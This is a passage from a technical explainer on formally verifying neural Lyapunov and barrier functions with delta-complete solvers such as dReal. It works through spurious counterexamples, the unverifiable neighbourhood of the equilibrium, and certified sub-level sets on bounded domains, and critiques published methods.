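Running the loop from the previous section without pruning shows how "delta-sat" can arise. After twelve halvings, the loop reaches the box [0.99968, 0.9999]. There −x lies in [−0.9999, −0.99968] and x³ in [0.99904, 0.99970], so the interval for their sum is about [−0.00086, 0.00002]. This interval contains zero, so the loop can't discard the box. The interval is also narrower than 0.001, so the loop stops and returns "delta-sat".

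One more halving would have ruled out both halves. With δ = 0.0005, the loop makes that split and returns "unsat", even though "delta-sat" would still be a correct answer. Pruning can also prove "unsat" at δ = 0.001. The constraint x ≤ x³ lets the solver replace the upper end of the range with its cube in each round, and after ten rounds the upper end is below 0.1. But the first round shrinks the range by only 0.0002, so a solver that stops pruning when progress is slow would not find this proof. To guarantee "unsat" from every delta-complete solver, δ has to be smaller than the margin, for example δ = 0.0001.

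### Telling a spurious counterexample from a real one

A spurious counterexample is a state that satisfies the weakened query but not the original one. You can detect one by evaluating the original conditions at the returned state, either exactly or with intervals tight enough to determine the sign. At x = 0.9998, for instance, the Lie derivative is about −0.0004, so that state does not violate the condition. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses the same test for ReLU networks. Its method runs the network forward at the proposed input, and if the violation disappears, the mismatch shows which neurons the solver should treat exactly.

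dReal returns a small box instead of a point, however, and testing one point doesn't clear the rest of the box. On [0.1, 1], V = |x| violates the decrease condition at exactly one state, x = 1, where the Lie derivative is zero. If the solver returned the box [0.9998, 1], its midpoint would pass the test, and we might wrongly dismiss a real counterexample.

Rerunning the solver with a smaller δ can prove that a counterexample was spurious. If the margin is positive, repeated halving eventually brings δ below it, and the solver must return "unsat". If the margin is zero, as on [0.1, 1], the solver returns "delta-sat" at every δ, so the halving never ends. No general method can determine in advance which case applies. Gao and colleagues prove that if no algorithm can decide a class of queries exactly, none can decide whether a query in that class keeps its truth value under the weakening.

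*Relating Syntactic and Semantic Perturbations of Hybrid Automata* (Roohi, Prabhakar and Viswanathan, 2018) proves a similar result for dReach, a tool that checks safety over a bounded time. If the system is safe and all constraints use non-strict inequalities, repeatedly reducing δ will eventually prove it safe. The restriction to non-strict inequalities matters for certificates too. For the earlier bad barrier candidate B(x) = x³ and the system x′ = 1, the weaker barrier condition gives the query "x³ = 0 and 3x² > 0", which has no solution. But its weakening, "|x³| ≤ δ and 3x² > −δ", has the solution x = 0 for every positive δ, so no choice of δ guarantees an answer of "unsat".

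Another option is to prove the condition by other means. Cao and colleagues treat "delta-sat" as inconclusive and pass the unchanged condition to a language-model agent, which tries to prove it in Lean, a proof checker. Their 81 verified certificates involved 296 conditions. Solvers settled 253 with "unsat" and returned "delta-sat" on eight. Lean accepted proofs of all eight, so those "delta-sat" answers were spurious.

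Spurious counterexamples slow a training loop but don't threaten correctness. Chang and colleagues add them to the training samples. Yarbrough and colleagues object that spurious counterexamples corrupt the training set, and count avoiding them as an advantage of an exact verifier. Spurious counterexamples may also stall the loop when training minimises the Lyapunov risk, the loss that Chang and colleagues use. A spurious counterexample where V is positive and the Lie derivative is −0.0004 adds nothing to that loss, so minimising the loss doesn't require changing the candidate there. Training towards a margin larger than δ, such as the 0.01 that Abate and colleagues use, makes the loss positive at such points.

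### Is a certificate that fails under small perturbations fragile?

Gao and colleagues argue that "delta-sat" is useful even when the counterexample is spurious, because a system that would become unsafe under some tiny perturbation "can hardly be regarded as safe in practice." This argument is about bounded model checking, where the query describes the system's transitions and unsafe states, so relaxing the query amounts to perturbing the model. For invariants, which are closer to certificates, they claim only that a small numerical perturbation would break the invariant's conditions.

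A Lyapunov query constrains V and its Lie derivative, so δ perturbs those values, not the physical system. *Converse Barrier Functions via Lyapunov Functions* (2020) defines a perturbation of the system, in which the velocity may be any vector within some distance r of f(x). The worst such error points along the gradient of V and raises the Lie derivative by r times the gradient's length. If r = δ, the two perturbations have the same maximum effect on the Lie derivative only where the gradient has length 1.

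For V = |x| the gradient does have length 1, and the fragility argument works. At x = 0.9999, a velocity error of 0.0002 really would stop the decrease. For other functions it can fail in both directions:

- V(x) = tanh(10x)² is a valid certificate on [0.1, 0.9], but it is almost flat at the right end, where its Lie derivative is about −0.0000002. A solver with δ = 0.001 may reject it. Yet the velocity there is −0.171, so only an error of 0.171 would stop the decrease.
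- Liu, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Neural Lyapunov Functions*, derive the function V(x) = −½ ln(1 − x²) for the same scalar system. Its Lie derivative is exactly −x². On [0.1, 0.9999] its margin is about 0.005, so the solver must accept it with δ = 0.001, even though a velocity error of 0.0002 at the right end would stop the decrease here too.

Multiplying V by a constant k > 0 can change the verdict, even though kV is a Lyapunov function exactly when V is and has the same family of sub-level sets. On [0.1, 0.9999], 10|x| has a margin of 0.002, so the solver must accept it at the default setting, but it may reject |x|. In the other direction, |x|/1000 is below 0.001 everywhere on [0.1, 0.9], so every state there satisfies the weakened query. Similarly, measuring time in milliseconds instead of seconds divides the Lie derivative by 1,000 without changing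 the physical system.

Therefore, neither "delta-sat" nor "unsat" measures physical robustness. The query has to encode robustness to disturbances explicitly, as a later section explains.

You can legitimately scale V up by a factor k to get a certificate accepted, because "unsat" is exact for kV and the conditions on kV and V are equivalent. However, the solver may have to split the domain into smaller boxes. The constraint k∇V(x)·f(x) ≥ −δ is the same as ∇V(x)·f(x) ≥ −δ/k, so scaling by k has the same effect on the two Lyapunov conditions as dividing δ by k. The advantage over a smaller δ is that other constraints in the query, such as the excluded ball around the origin, keep their original tolerance.

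## Why does the check break down at the equilibrium?

A Lyapunov function has no margin at the equilibrium. V is zero there by definition, and the Lie derivative is zero for every candidate because the velocity is zero. A delta-complete solver is guaranteed to return "unsat" only when there is a margin, so it can't verify the conditions at the equilibrium. Most tools exclude a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium and check the rest. This proves less than convergence to the equilibrium, which some newer methods can prove.

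### A margin that shrinks to zero

The falsification query excludes the origin by requiring x ≠ 0, which can be written as |x| > 0. The weakening changes this to |x| > −δ, which is true of every state. The origin then satisfies both halves of the weakened Lyapunov query, however small δ is. Liu and colleagues point out the same problem for a related inequality.

Splitting boxes without a tolerance also fails. For V = |x| and the scalar system x′ = −x + x³, the interval for the Lie derivative on a box [0, h] is [−h, h³], which contains zero. After a small box is halved, the right half passes the check, but the left half still contains the origin and has the same problem. Exact polynomial arithmetic avoids this problem but works only for polynomial queries.

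Suppose we exclude a neighbourhood through the variable's range, r ≤ |x| ≤ 0.9, which the weakening leaves alone. With δ = 0.001, "unsat" is assured only if r is above these values:

| Candidate | Lie derivative near 0 | r for the decrease half | r for the positivity half |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh(x)² | about −2x² | 0.022 | 0.032 |
| \|x\| | about −\|x\| | 0.001 | 0.001 |

We can skip the positivity half of the check for tanh(x)², because a square is never negative and tanh is zero only at 0. The other half still requires a hole of radius 0.022, about 22 times the radius for |x|. This ratio grows as the hole shrinks. At r = 10⁻⁶, δ has to be below 10⁻⁶ for |x| but below 2 × 10⁻¹² for tanh(x)².

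Every smooth candidate is hard to check near the equilibrium because its Lie derivative vanishes at least quadratically there. The candidate has its minimum at the origin, so its gradient is zero there, and so is the velocity. A ReLU candidate's gradient is instead constant on each activation region, so its Lie derivative can vanish as slowly as the velocity does.

Barrier functions usually avoid the problem because their decrease condition applies on the surface B = 0, and the equilibrium normally lies well inside the safe set.

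### What is still proved

Let H be the hole, a small ball around the origin, and let b be the largest value of V on H. Suppose the solver has proved that the Lie derivative is negative on the rest of the domain, and that the sub-level set V ≤ b fits inside the domain. (The next section explains how to check the fit.) Any state in the domain with V > b is outside H, so V decreases there. A trajectory that starts in a larger sub-level set, also inside the domain, therefore reaches V ≤ b in finite time and can't leave.

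This property, called practical stability, means that trajectories end up in a known small set around the equilibrium and stay there. It doesn't guarantee that they converge to the equilibrium itself.

The final set can be much larger than the hole. For V = x² + 100y² and a hole of radius 0.1, b is 1, and the set V ≤ 1 extends to x = ±1. If the domain has radius 0.8, this set doesn't fit, and a trajectory could pass through the hole and then leave the domain. An "unsat" answer on the domain minus the hole doesn't show whether the set fits, so the fit needs a separate check.

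In 2019 Gao, Kapinski and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into a proof rule that tolerates numerical error. It uses two balls, one inside the other, and asks for three things:

- V is at most β on the inner ball.
- V is at least α outside the outer ball, where α > β.
- The Lie derivative is at most −γ outside the inner ball, where γ > 0.

A trajectory that starts in the inner ball can't leave the outer one, because V would have to rise from β to α after the trajectory last left the inner ball, in a region where V only falls. Every condition can have slack, so a small enough δ guarantees "unsat". For tanh(x)² and the scalar system, balls of radius 0.05 and 0.1 work at δ = 0.001, with β = 0.004, α = 0.007 and γ = 0.003.

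### What the hole can hide

Sometimes the hole contains only states that the solver is too coarse to clear. But it can also contain real violations.

The candidate may be wrong near the equilibrium. For example, V(x) = tanh(x)² + 0.001·tanh(x) is negative just to the left of the origin, so it isn't a Lyapunov function, but it passes the check at δ = 0.001 outside a hole of radius 0.05. An ordinary tanh network is likely to have this flaw, because training brings its minimum close to the origin but rarely exactly onto it. This doesn't affect practical stability, since the argument above doesn't depend on V(0) = 0.

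The equilibrium itself may also be unstable. For x′ = 0.01x − x³ and V = |x|, the Lie derivative is at most −0.006 when 0.2 ≤ |x| ≤ 0.9, so a solver with δ = 0.001 must return "unsat" on that range. Yet trajectories that start near the origin move away from it and settle at 0.1 or −0.1. In the plane, they could instead settle onto a small periodic orbit inside the hole, with no other equilibrium there.

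### Neural Lyapunov Control

The holes in *Neural Lyapunov Control* are large enough for these distinctions to matter. Chang and colleagues train a tanh network V and a controller together in the learner-verifier loop. V starts from random weights, but the controller starts from the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard optimal controller for the linearised system, because random starting controllers rarely train well. They use an optional loss term to enlarge the region of attraction by controlling how fast V grows with distance from the origin.

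Their bound ε applies to the squared distance from the origin, so the hole has radius √ε. They tested the method on an inverted pendulum, a wheeled vehicle following a circular path, a ducted fan (a model of a hovering aircraft) and a two-link balancing robot. The paper's table gives no unit for the times below, but they are presumably in seconds.

| System | State variables | Learning time | Solver time | ε | Hole radius | Radius of verified domain |
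|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 25.5 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 6 |
| Path following | 2 | 36.3 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Ducted fan | 6 | 1,455 | 50.8 | 0.01 | 0.1 | not given |
| Two-link balancing | 4 | 6,000 | 458 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Chang and colleagues report regions of attraction 300% to 600% larger than those from LQR. They describe the states inside the hole as physically insignificant disturbances, and intend its radius, √ε, to be far smaller than the domain's. For the pendulum, the hole's radius is a thirtieth of the domain's, but the hole still includes angle errors of 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees). The ratio is an eighth for path following and a fifth for the two-link robot. The practical-stability argument needs a level set of V that contains the hole and fits inside the domain. For the robot, there could be none if V is quadratic and its level sets are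 more than five times as long as they are wide.

Training used ε = 0.25 and δ = 0.01, and a final run rechecked the result with the smaller ε in the table. An ε of 0.25 excludes a radius of 0.5 around the origin, which is the whole verified domain of the two-link robot. If training used that same domain, the solver had almost nothing to check until the final run. That run must also have used a smaller δ, because relaxing ε = 0.01 by δ = 0.01 would have put the origin back into the query.

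They emphasise that the choice of ε and δ doesn't affect the stability guarantee. This is right for δ, but it is right for ε only if the guarantee means practical stability, because their query excludes the hole around the equilibrium.

The results for the ducted fan and the robot have a more serious weakness. After training had converged, Chang and colleagues "numerically relaxed the conditions slightly" to avoid numerical issues in dReal. Unlike a delta-weakening of the query, this makes violations harder to find, so an invalid candidate can pass. Because the paper doesn't state how large the relaxation was, the "unsat" answers for these two systems, the largest of the four, don't establish even practical stability.

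### Smaller holes

By late 2026 the holes were much smaller. Yarbrough and colleagues leave out only the states whose coordinates are all below 10⁻⁶ in size. They describe this radius as two to four orders of magnitude smaller than in competing verifiers, which puts those between 0.0001 and 0.01. The holes of radius 0.1 in *Neural Lyapunov Control* are five orders of magnitude larger than theirs. (These comparisons are rough, because a radius depends on the units of the state variables.)

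Their explanation is that the gradient of a ReLU network is constant on each region, so their verifier only has to bound the vector field, and the bounds stay tight at small values. The margin also shrinks more slowly, which should help.

They also build part of the requirement into the network. They fix the first layer's offsets at zero, so every first-layer boundary passes through the origin, and they shift the output after each training iteration so that V(0) = 0. Their positivity check doesn't need to exclude a region around the origin, because it only evaluates V at the corners of the activation regions.

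The hole remains for the decrease condition, however. Their theorem concludes that the system is asymptotically stable, but it assumes the condition is checked at every state except the origin. The check they run leaves out the whole hole, so on its own it proves practical stability at a scale of about 10⁻⁶. That difference hardly matters for most engineering purposes, but a hole of any size could still hide an unstable equilibrium.

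### Proving the neighbourhood with a quadratic function

A separate proof for the neighbourhood can remove the hole altogether. Liu and colleagues use a quadratic function near the origin and the network everywhere else. The quadratic part is a textbook construction:

1. Write f(x) = Ax + g(x), where A is the matrix of partial derivatives of f at the origin. The remainder g shrinks faster than ‖x‖ near the origin.
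2. Solve PA + AᵀP = −I for the matrix P, where I is the identity matrix.
3. Use V_P(x) = xᵀPx, whose Lie derivative is −‖x‖² + 2xᵀPg(x).

V_P decreases wherever 2xᵀPg(x) ≤ s‖x‖² for some s below 1, such as 0.9999. But both sides are zero at the origin, so dReal would still report a counterexample there.

The mean value theorem solves this. Since g(0) = 0, the size of Pg(x) is at most ‖x‖ times the largest value of ‖P·Dg‖ on the line from the origin to x, where Dg is the matrix of partial derivatives of g. We can cancel ‖x‖² from both sides, so it is enough to prove that 2‖P·Dg(x)‖ ≤ s on an ellipsoid V_P(x) ≤ c. At the origin, where the margin used to vanish, Dg is zero, so the left side is 0 and the margin takes its largest value, s = 0.9999.

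For x′ = −x + x³, we have A = −1, g(x) = x³ and P = 1/2. The condition becomes 3x² ≤ 0.9999. With c = 0.16, the ellipsoid is the interval |x| ≤ 0.566, where 3x² is at most 0.96, so the check passes with δ = 0.001. This condition is stricter than necessary, since the original inequality holds almost up to |x| = 1.

The solver then joins the network W to this local proof by checking two conditions, for levels c₁ < c₂ and some ε > 0:

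- W falls at a rate of at least ε wherever c₁ ≤ W(x) ≤ c₂.
- Every state with W(x) ≤ c₁ also satisfies V_P(x) ≤ c.

If the set W ≤ c₂ also avoids the domain's boundary, every trajectory that starts in it converges to the origin. W falls to c₁ in finite time, which puts the state inside the ellipsoid, where V_P guarantees convergence.

With W = tanh(x)², we can take c₁ = 0.2 and c₂ = 0.5. The inner set is |x| ≤ 0.481, which lies inside |x| ≤ 0.566. In the shell 0.481 ≤ |x| ≤ 0.881, W falls at a rate of at least 0.139. This proves convergence from every state with |x| ≤ 0.881, including those near the origin. The flawed candidate tanh(x)² + 0.001·tanh(x) works with the same two levels, because the proof does not depend on how W behaves near the origin.

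Liu and colleagues applied the method to the reversed Van der Pol oscillator, a planar system in which the states that converge lie inside a periodic orbit. The quadratic proof covered an ellipse with c = 0.29, which reaches about 0.5 from the origin in one coordinate and 0.6 in the other. A network with three layers of ten neurons extended the proof to 96% of the region of attraction, but verification took almost seven hours. A two-layer network covered 87% in 31 seconds.

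*LyZNet* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2024) automated the procedure and added a step, enlarging the ellipsoid as far as the quadratic function allows before attaching the network to the larger ellipsoid. On a model of two connected power generators, the final set covered 82% of the region of attraction, compared with 19% for a degree-six polynomial Lyapunov function.

Occasionally the local proof is enough by itself. In *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2023) consider an inverted pendulum with a linear controller. The only nonzero entry of Dg is cos(x₁) − 1, which stays between −2 and 0 on the whole plane. The condition therefore holds everywhere, and dReal proved global stability within a millisecond.

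The construction's main restriction is that the matrix equation has a suitable solution only if all eigenvalues of A have negative real parts, which means that nearby trajectories approach the origin exponentially fast. The system x′ = −x³ is asymptotically stable, but its A is zero, so the construction doesn't apply.

### Networks that are correct near the origin by construction

Another approach is to choose an architecture that satisfies the conditions near the origin for any weights. Liu credits earlier work with Fitzsimmons, *On Strict Verification of Neural Lyapunov Functions* (2025), with making a standard feedforward network strictly verifiable without a separate quadratic function. That method still assumes exponential stability.

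Liu drops this assumption with what he calls an anchored network:

H(x) = V_p(x)·exp(N(x) − N(0)).

N is a tanh network, and V_p is the anchor, a simple function already proved to work near the origin. The exponential is always positive, so H is zero only at the origin. The exponential equals 1 there, so H behaves like the anchor nearby. The network's contribution to the Lie derivative shrinks faster than the anchor's as x approaches the origin. So for every choice of weights, H decreases along trajectories in some neighbourhood of the origin.

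The anchor is homogeneous, meaning that scaling x by a factor λ > 0 multiplies V_p by a fixed power of λ. Near the origin, the vector field must also be close to a homogeneous field that is itself asymptotically stable. This allows both linear behaviour such as −x and cubic behaviour such as −x³. Because of the scaling, proving that the anchor decreases on the unit sphere proves it at every distance from the origin, and the margin on the sphere isn't zero.

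The size of the safe neighbourhood depends on the weights, but Liu gives an explicit test for a ball of radius ρ. For x′ = −x + x³ with the anchor x², it becomes

2ρ² + Kρ(1 + ρ²) < 2,

where K bounds the slope of N on the ball. If K = 1, the test proves decrease up to a distance of about 0.69, and if K = 10, up to about 0.18. A solver then has to check only the states outside the ball.

For those states, Liu divides the Lie derivative by H and by a power of ‖x‖ that removes the remaining shrinkage. When the field is nearly linear at the origin, this gives the relative rate at which H falls. In the scalar example with H = x², that rate is 2(1 − x²), which approaches 2 at the origin, while the Lie derivative itself approaches 0.

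Liu verified two planar systems this way, using both dReal and α,β-CROWN, a neural-network verifier that runs on graphics processors. One system has a cubic leading part for which no polynomial Lyapunov function exists, so neither the quadratic argument nor polynomial candidates would work on that part.

For a ten-dimensional system, Liu only tested a sample of 262,144 points at distances between 10⁻¹² and 10⁻³ from the origin. The rescaled derivative was below −0.01 at all of them. At a distance of 10⁻¹², the raw Lie derivative is on the order of 10⁻²⁴, far too small for a practical δ. The samples aren't a proof, and he says high-dimensional certificates remain challenging for both solvers.

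## What does a certificate checked on a bounded region guarantee?

If a solver proves that V decreases at every state in a box, the guarantee covers only trajectories that stay in the box. A trajectory that starts inside can leave, and the solver has checked nothing outside, so the proof doesn't show that every trajectory starting in the box converges. The usual way to identify trajectories that stay is to find a sub-level set of V that lies entirely inside the box.

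The reversed Van der Pol oscillator, x₁′ = −x₂ and x₂′ = x₁ − (1 − x₁²)x₂, shows the difference. Take V = 1.5x₁² − x₁x₂ + x₂², the quadratic function that Liu and colleagues use near the origin, on the square [−0.5, 0.5]². Its Lie derivative is

−x₁² − x₂² + x₁²x₂(2x₂ − x₁).

On the square, x₂(2x₂ − x₁) is at most 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, so the last term is at most 0.75x₁². The Lie derivative is therefore negative everywhere on the square except at the origin. But at the state (−0.5, 0.3) on the left edge, x₁′ = −0.3, so the trajectory leaves the square at once, even though V is falling.

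V equals 0.615 at that state, and much of the curve V = 0.615 lies outside the square, so the trajectory can leave the square even while V decreases. The smallest value of V on the edge of the square is about 0.208, at (1/6, 0.5) and the opposite point. If a trajectory starts inside the square with V below 0.208, V would have to increase for it to reach the edge, so it stays inside and converges.

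The set V ≤ c is an ellipse with area πc/√1.25, which for c = 0.208 is 59% of the square. The other 41% also passes the decrease check, but the check provides no guarantee there.

Those states may still be stable. On the larger rectangle [−0.75, 0.75] × [−0.9, 0.9], V still decreases everywhere except at the origin, and its smallest value on the edge is 0.675, which exceeds 0.615. A check on the larger rectangle therefore proves that the trajectory through (−0.5, 0.3) converges.

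*Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) uses the largest sub-level set of V inside the verified box as a region of attraction, because the box itself isn't invariant. The paper also reports that this set can be small, because the search keeps V fixed and varies only the level.

### How the loss grows with dimension

If the sub-level sets are round, the largest one inside the box is the ball that just fits. In two dimensions, a ball fills 79% of its enclosing cube. In six dimensions it fills 8%, and in ten dimensions only 0.25%, because almost all of a high-dimensional cube's volume is near its corners.

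Matching the shape of the box to V helps a little. For the Van der Pol example, a rectangle with the right proportions raises the share from 59% to 72%. A ReLU network can represent the function V(x) = max |xᵢ|, which would avoid the loss because its sub-level sets are cubes. However, this function decreases only if the vector field points into the cube on every face, which is true of few systems.

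Percentages in high dimensions also depend on how the samples were drawn. For a ten-dimensional system on [−40, 40]¹⁰, Liu reports that about 50% of roughly a million random points fall in the tested sub-level set. He drew the largest absolute coordinate of each point uniformly between 0 and 40, which puts far more points near the centre than uniform sampling of the box would. A centred cube half as wide as the box would also contain half of these points but only 0.1% of the box's volume.

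### Finding and proving the level

The level c has to be below the minimum of V on the boundary of the box. Gradient descent from many boundary points gives a good estimate of this minimum, but the estimate can be too high if the search misses the lowest point. A solver therefore has to prove the chosen level by answering one more falsification query:

there is an x on a face of the box such that V(x) ≤ c.

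A box in n dimensions has 2n faces, and each face needs a query with n − 1 free variables to check that V stays above the level c there. On the face x₂ = 0.5 of the Van der Pol square, V is 1.5(x₁ − 1/6)² + 0.2083, so its minimum is 0.2083. With δ = 0.001, a delta-complete solver searching this face for a point where V ≤ c must return "unsat" for c = 0.207. It may return "delta-sat" for c = 0.208, because the minimum exceeds c by only 0.0003, which is less than δ.

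If the query fails, bisection can find a level that passes. *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* (2026) starts with the interval from zero to a sampled minimum, halves it twelve times, and multiplies the last verified level by 0.99.

The certified set is only the part of the sub-level set inside the box, because V can fall below c again farther out. For the scalar system x′ = −x + x³, the function V(x) = sin²(x) decreases along trajectories on [−0.9, 0.9] except at the origin, and its value at both ends is 0.61, so the level c = 0.5 passes the check. But V is also below 0.5 near x = π, where trajectories diverge to infinity. *SCORE* (2026) avoids this problem by using only the connected piece of the sub-level set that contains the origin and requiring it to be closed and bounded. The same problem can arise with tanh networks,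 since training does not control their values outside the box.

### When the state moves in steps

A continuous-time trajectory has to cross a face of the box to leave it, but a discrete-time trajectory can jump from inside the box to a state well beyond the face, where V may also be low. The decrease condition V(f(x)) < V(x) doesn't rule out such a jump, so the check has to cover every state the system can reach from the box in one step.

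Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, do this with a second, larger box:

1. Prove that V decreases at every state of the inner box except the origin.
2. Choose an outer box that contains all one-step successors of the inner box.
3. Let c* be the minimum of V over the shell between the two boxes.
4. Choose any positive c below c*.

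Suppose a state in the inner box with V < c stepped into the shell. V would be at least c* there, but the decrease condition requires it to be below c. So the next state is still in the inner box, with V < c, and the argument repeats. (They also leave out a neighbourhood of the origin, so this gives practical stability at most.)

In their proposition, they also claim that the inner box contains every state in the whole space with V < c. This doesn't follow from their assumptions, which don't constrain V outside the outer box. The algorithm they run avoids the problem by keeping only states in the inner box. The claim also holds if all sub-level sets of V are connected. This is true for two of their architectures, a convex network and a PLNet, which has built-in quadratic bounds, but it isn't guaranteed for an ordinary ReLU network.

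Checking the faces is enough even in discrete time if f is continuous and the state starts in the connected piece of the sub-level set that contains the origin. Because f is continuous, the image of this piece is also connected. The image contains the origin, and V is at most c on it. To extend outside the box, the image would have to cross a face, where V exceeds c. This argument fails for a controller that switches abruptly, and it doesn't cover other pieces of the sub-level set.

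In Ledesma Martin and Pauli's pendulum experiments, the certified region was much smaller than the square on which they proved decrease. The square had area 576, while the certified region averaged 132 (23% of the square) for the PLNet and 40 (7%) for an ordinary ReLU network. In a separate test, tightening the PLNet's bounds made its sub-level sets rounder and raised the share to 45%, while the loosest bounds gave 11%.

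They then enlarged the verified square ring by ring, without retraining, until a ring failed or they reached the limit. The PLNet's average certified area rose from 132 to 821, so the choice of box had mostly limited its original region, as with the Van der Pol square.

### Checking decrease only where it is needed

If the guarantee covers only a sub-level set, there is no reason to require decrease in the rest of the box. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, build this into the query. For discrete-time systems, they ask the verifier to prove that every x in the box satisfies at least one of these:

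- V(x) ≥ ρ.
- V(f(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), and f(x) is in the box.

Here ρ is the level and κ > 0 sets the rate of decrease. States with V(x) ≥ ρ pass the check automatically. For the rest, the next state stays in the box and its V is at most 1 − κ times the current value. The set of states in the box with V < ρ is therefore invariant, and trajectories that start in it converge.

The same idea works in continuous time. For x′ = −x + x³ and V = |x|, the decrease check fails on [−1.2, 1.2] because trajectories that start with |x| > 1 diverge. When the query is restricted to |x| ≤ 0.9, the only counterexample is the origin. V equals 1.2 on the faces of the box, so the sublevel set |x| ≤ 0.9 lies inside it and is a certified region of attraction, even though the decrease condition fails elsewhere in the box.

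Another advantage is that the certified set can touch the faces of the box. Yang and colleagues give the example f(x) = 0.9x with V(x) = x₁² + x₂² on [−1, 1]². Every step moves the state closer to the origin and keeps it in the square, so the new method certifies the whole square when ρ is above 2. The older method, which takes the largest sub-level set inside the box, certifies only the unit disc. In a ten-dimensional version of this example, the older method would certify 0.25% of the box, while the new one would still certify all of it.

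Yang and colleagues also object that the older method's set isn't guaranteed to be invariant. For the continuous systems they study, invariance can fail only on pieces of the sub-level set away from the origin, by the connectedness argument above.

The new condition made verification possible for a six-variable model of a drone moving in a vertical plane. When training required the Lyapunov function to decrease on the whole box, a gradient-based search always found violations, so no candidate reached verification. When training required this only on the sub-level set, verification succeeded in 1.1 hours.

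In continuous time, letting the set touch a face requires a condition on the direction of motion. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on the verifier that Yang and colleagues use, requires that the vector field not point outward wherever the sub-level set meets a face. On the Van der Pol square this raises the level from 0.208 to 0.30:

- On the top edge, x₂′ = x₁ − 0.5(1 − x₁²), which is positive only for x₁ above 0.414. V is at least 0.3002 on that part of the edge.
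- On the left and right edges, V is at least 0.3125, so the set V ≤ 0.30 doesn't reach them.
- The bottom edge mirrors the top.

The ellipse V ≤ 0.30 extends beyond the top and bottom edges of the square, but trajectories enter the square through those parts of the edges. The part of the ellipse inside the square is therefore invariant, and it fills 78% of the square instead of 59%.

A certificate of this kind means little unless the paper also reports the size of the certified set, because almost every state passes automatically when ρ is tiny. Yarbrough and colleagues report that two runs of a competing method by Li and colleagues certified only an infinitesimal domain on a two-link robot arm.

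The stated domain also has to match the one in the code. Yang and colleagues found a mismatch in earlier work by Wu and colleagues on a six-variable aircraft model. The intended domain was a cube minus a small cube around the origin, where all coordinates are below 0.1 in absolute value. The code left out every state with any coordinate below 0.1 in absolute value, which removes 47% of the cube's volume (1 − 0.9⁶) instead of one millionth. Wu and colleagues corrected the code, but Yang and colleagues found that training on the aircraft model then failed to finish.

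### Barrier functions on a bounded box

A barrier proof has the same weakness, because a trajectory might leave the box and return on the unsafe side. One example is the rotation x₁′ = −x₂, x₂′ = x₁ on the box [−1, 1] × [0.1, 1], with B(x) = x₁, initial states around (−0.5, 0.5), and unsafe states where x₁ ≥ 0.2. On the surface B = 0 the Lie derivative is −x₂, which is at most −0.1, so all three barrier conditions hold on the box. But the trajectory from (−0.5, 0.5) leaves through the bottom, circles below the origin, and re-enters the box at about (0.7, 0.1), which is unsafe.

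If we know nothing about the system outside the box, the surface B = 0 must enclose the initial states without reaching the faces. The solver can check this by proving that B > 0 on every face, which treats everything outside the box as unsafe. The set B ≤ 0 is then invariant, so behaviour outside the box doesn't matter. In discrete time, B must also be positive at every state outside the box the system can reach in one step.

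The surface B = 0 may meet a face of the region if the vector field doesn't point outward on the part of the face where B ≤ 0. For some systems this follows from the model. For example, in an epidemic model whose variables are the infected fractions of several populations, no fraction can fall below 0 or rise above 1. An angle that runs from −π to π has no physical boundary at those values, because they represent the same position. But B must then take the same value at both ends, or it could jump past zero when a trajectory crosses from one end to the other.

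If the whole box is invariant and contains no unsafe states, every trajectory that starts in it stays safe, and no barrier function is needed. Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, test for invariance by using a verifier to try to prove that every state in the box is still in the box after one step. They note that a highly nonlinear system is unlikely to have a box-shaped invariant set in its original coordinates, so they train an invertible network to change coordinates and check a cube in the new ones. This cube corresponds to a curved region of the original space.

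The check covers only the moments when the controller acts. For a physical system that moves continuously between those moments, the method enlarges the invariant set by a bound on that movement and requires the larger set to avoid the unsafe states.

### From a box to the whole space

An equilibrium is globally stable if it is stable and every trajectory converges to it. Checking larger and larger boxes never proves this, because each box leaves an unbounded region unchecked. Liu and colleagues study a planar system whose region of attraction is unbounded, but their certificate can only cover states inside the box [−6, 6]².

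Even a proof that V is positive and decreasing at every state except the origin isn't enough. V also has to grow without bound as the state moves away from the origin in any direction. Otherwise some sub-level sets are unbounded, and a trajectory can escape to infinity while V falls. A textbook example uses

V = x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + x₂²

with the system x₁′ = −6x₁/u² + 2x₂ and x₂′ = −2(x₁ + x₂)/u², where u = 1 + x₁². The Lie derivative is −12x₁²/u⁴ − 4x₂²/u², which is negative everywhere except at the origin. Yet on the trajectory from (10, 1), x₂ stays above 0.99 and x₁ grows by about 2 per unit of time forever. V settles towards a value just below 2 instead of falling to zero.

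A tanh network with finitely many neurons is bounded on the whole space, so it can't satisfy the growth condition by itself. Adding a term such as ‖x‖² provides the growth, but decrease outside the box still needs a proof. One option is to prove separately that every trajectory eventually enters the certified region. Another is to use special structure, as the scaling argument for homogeneous systems in the previous section does.

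### Does certifying the whole domain cover more?

Yarbrough and colleagues say that, unlike methods that certify a region of attraction, their tool Hyperlyve certifies the entire given domain, "typically resulting in a significantly larger certified volume." Their stability theorem applies "within the domain of interest," but none of its tests checks whether trajectories stay in that domain.

One of their benchmarks uses the planar system that Abate and colleagues certified on a disc, x₁′ = −x₁ + x₁x₂ and x₂′ = −x₂, but on the square [−10, 10]². At the corner (10, 10), x₁′ is 90, so the trajectory leaves the square immediately. In the exact solution, x₁ climbs to about 8,100 before it comes back. Trajectories from 35% of the square leave it at some point. They all converge eventually, because the system is globally stable, but a check restricted to the square can't prove that.

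One volume therefore measures the set of states where V decreases, while the other measures a set of states from which trajectories provably converge. For a fair comparison, Hyperlyve would need to find an invariant part of the domain, for example with the face query, and report its volume.

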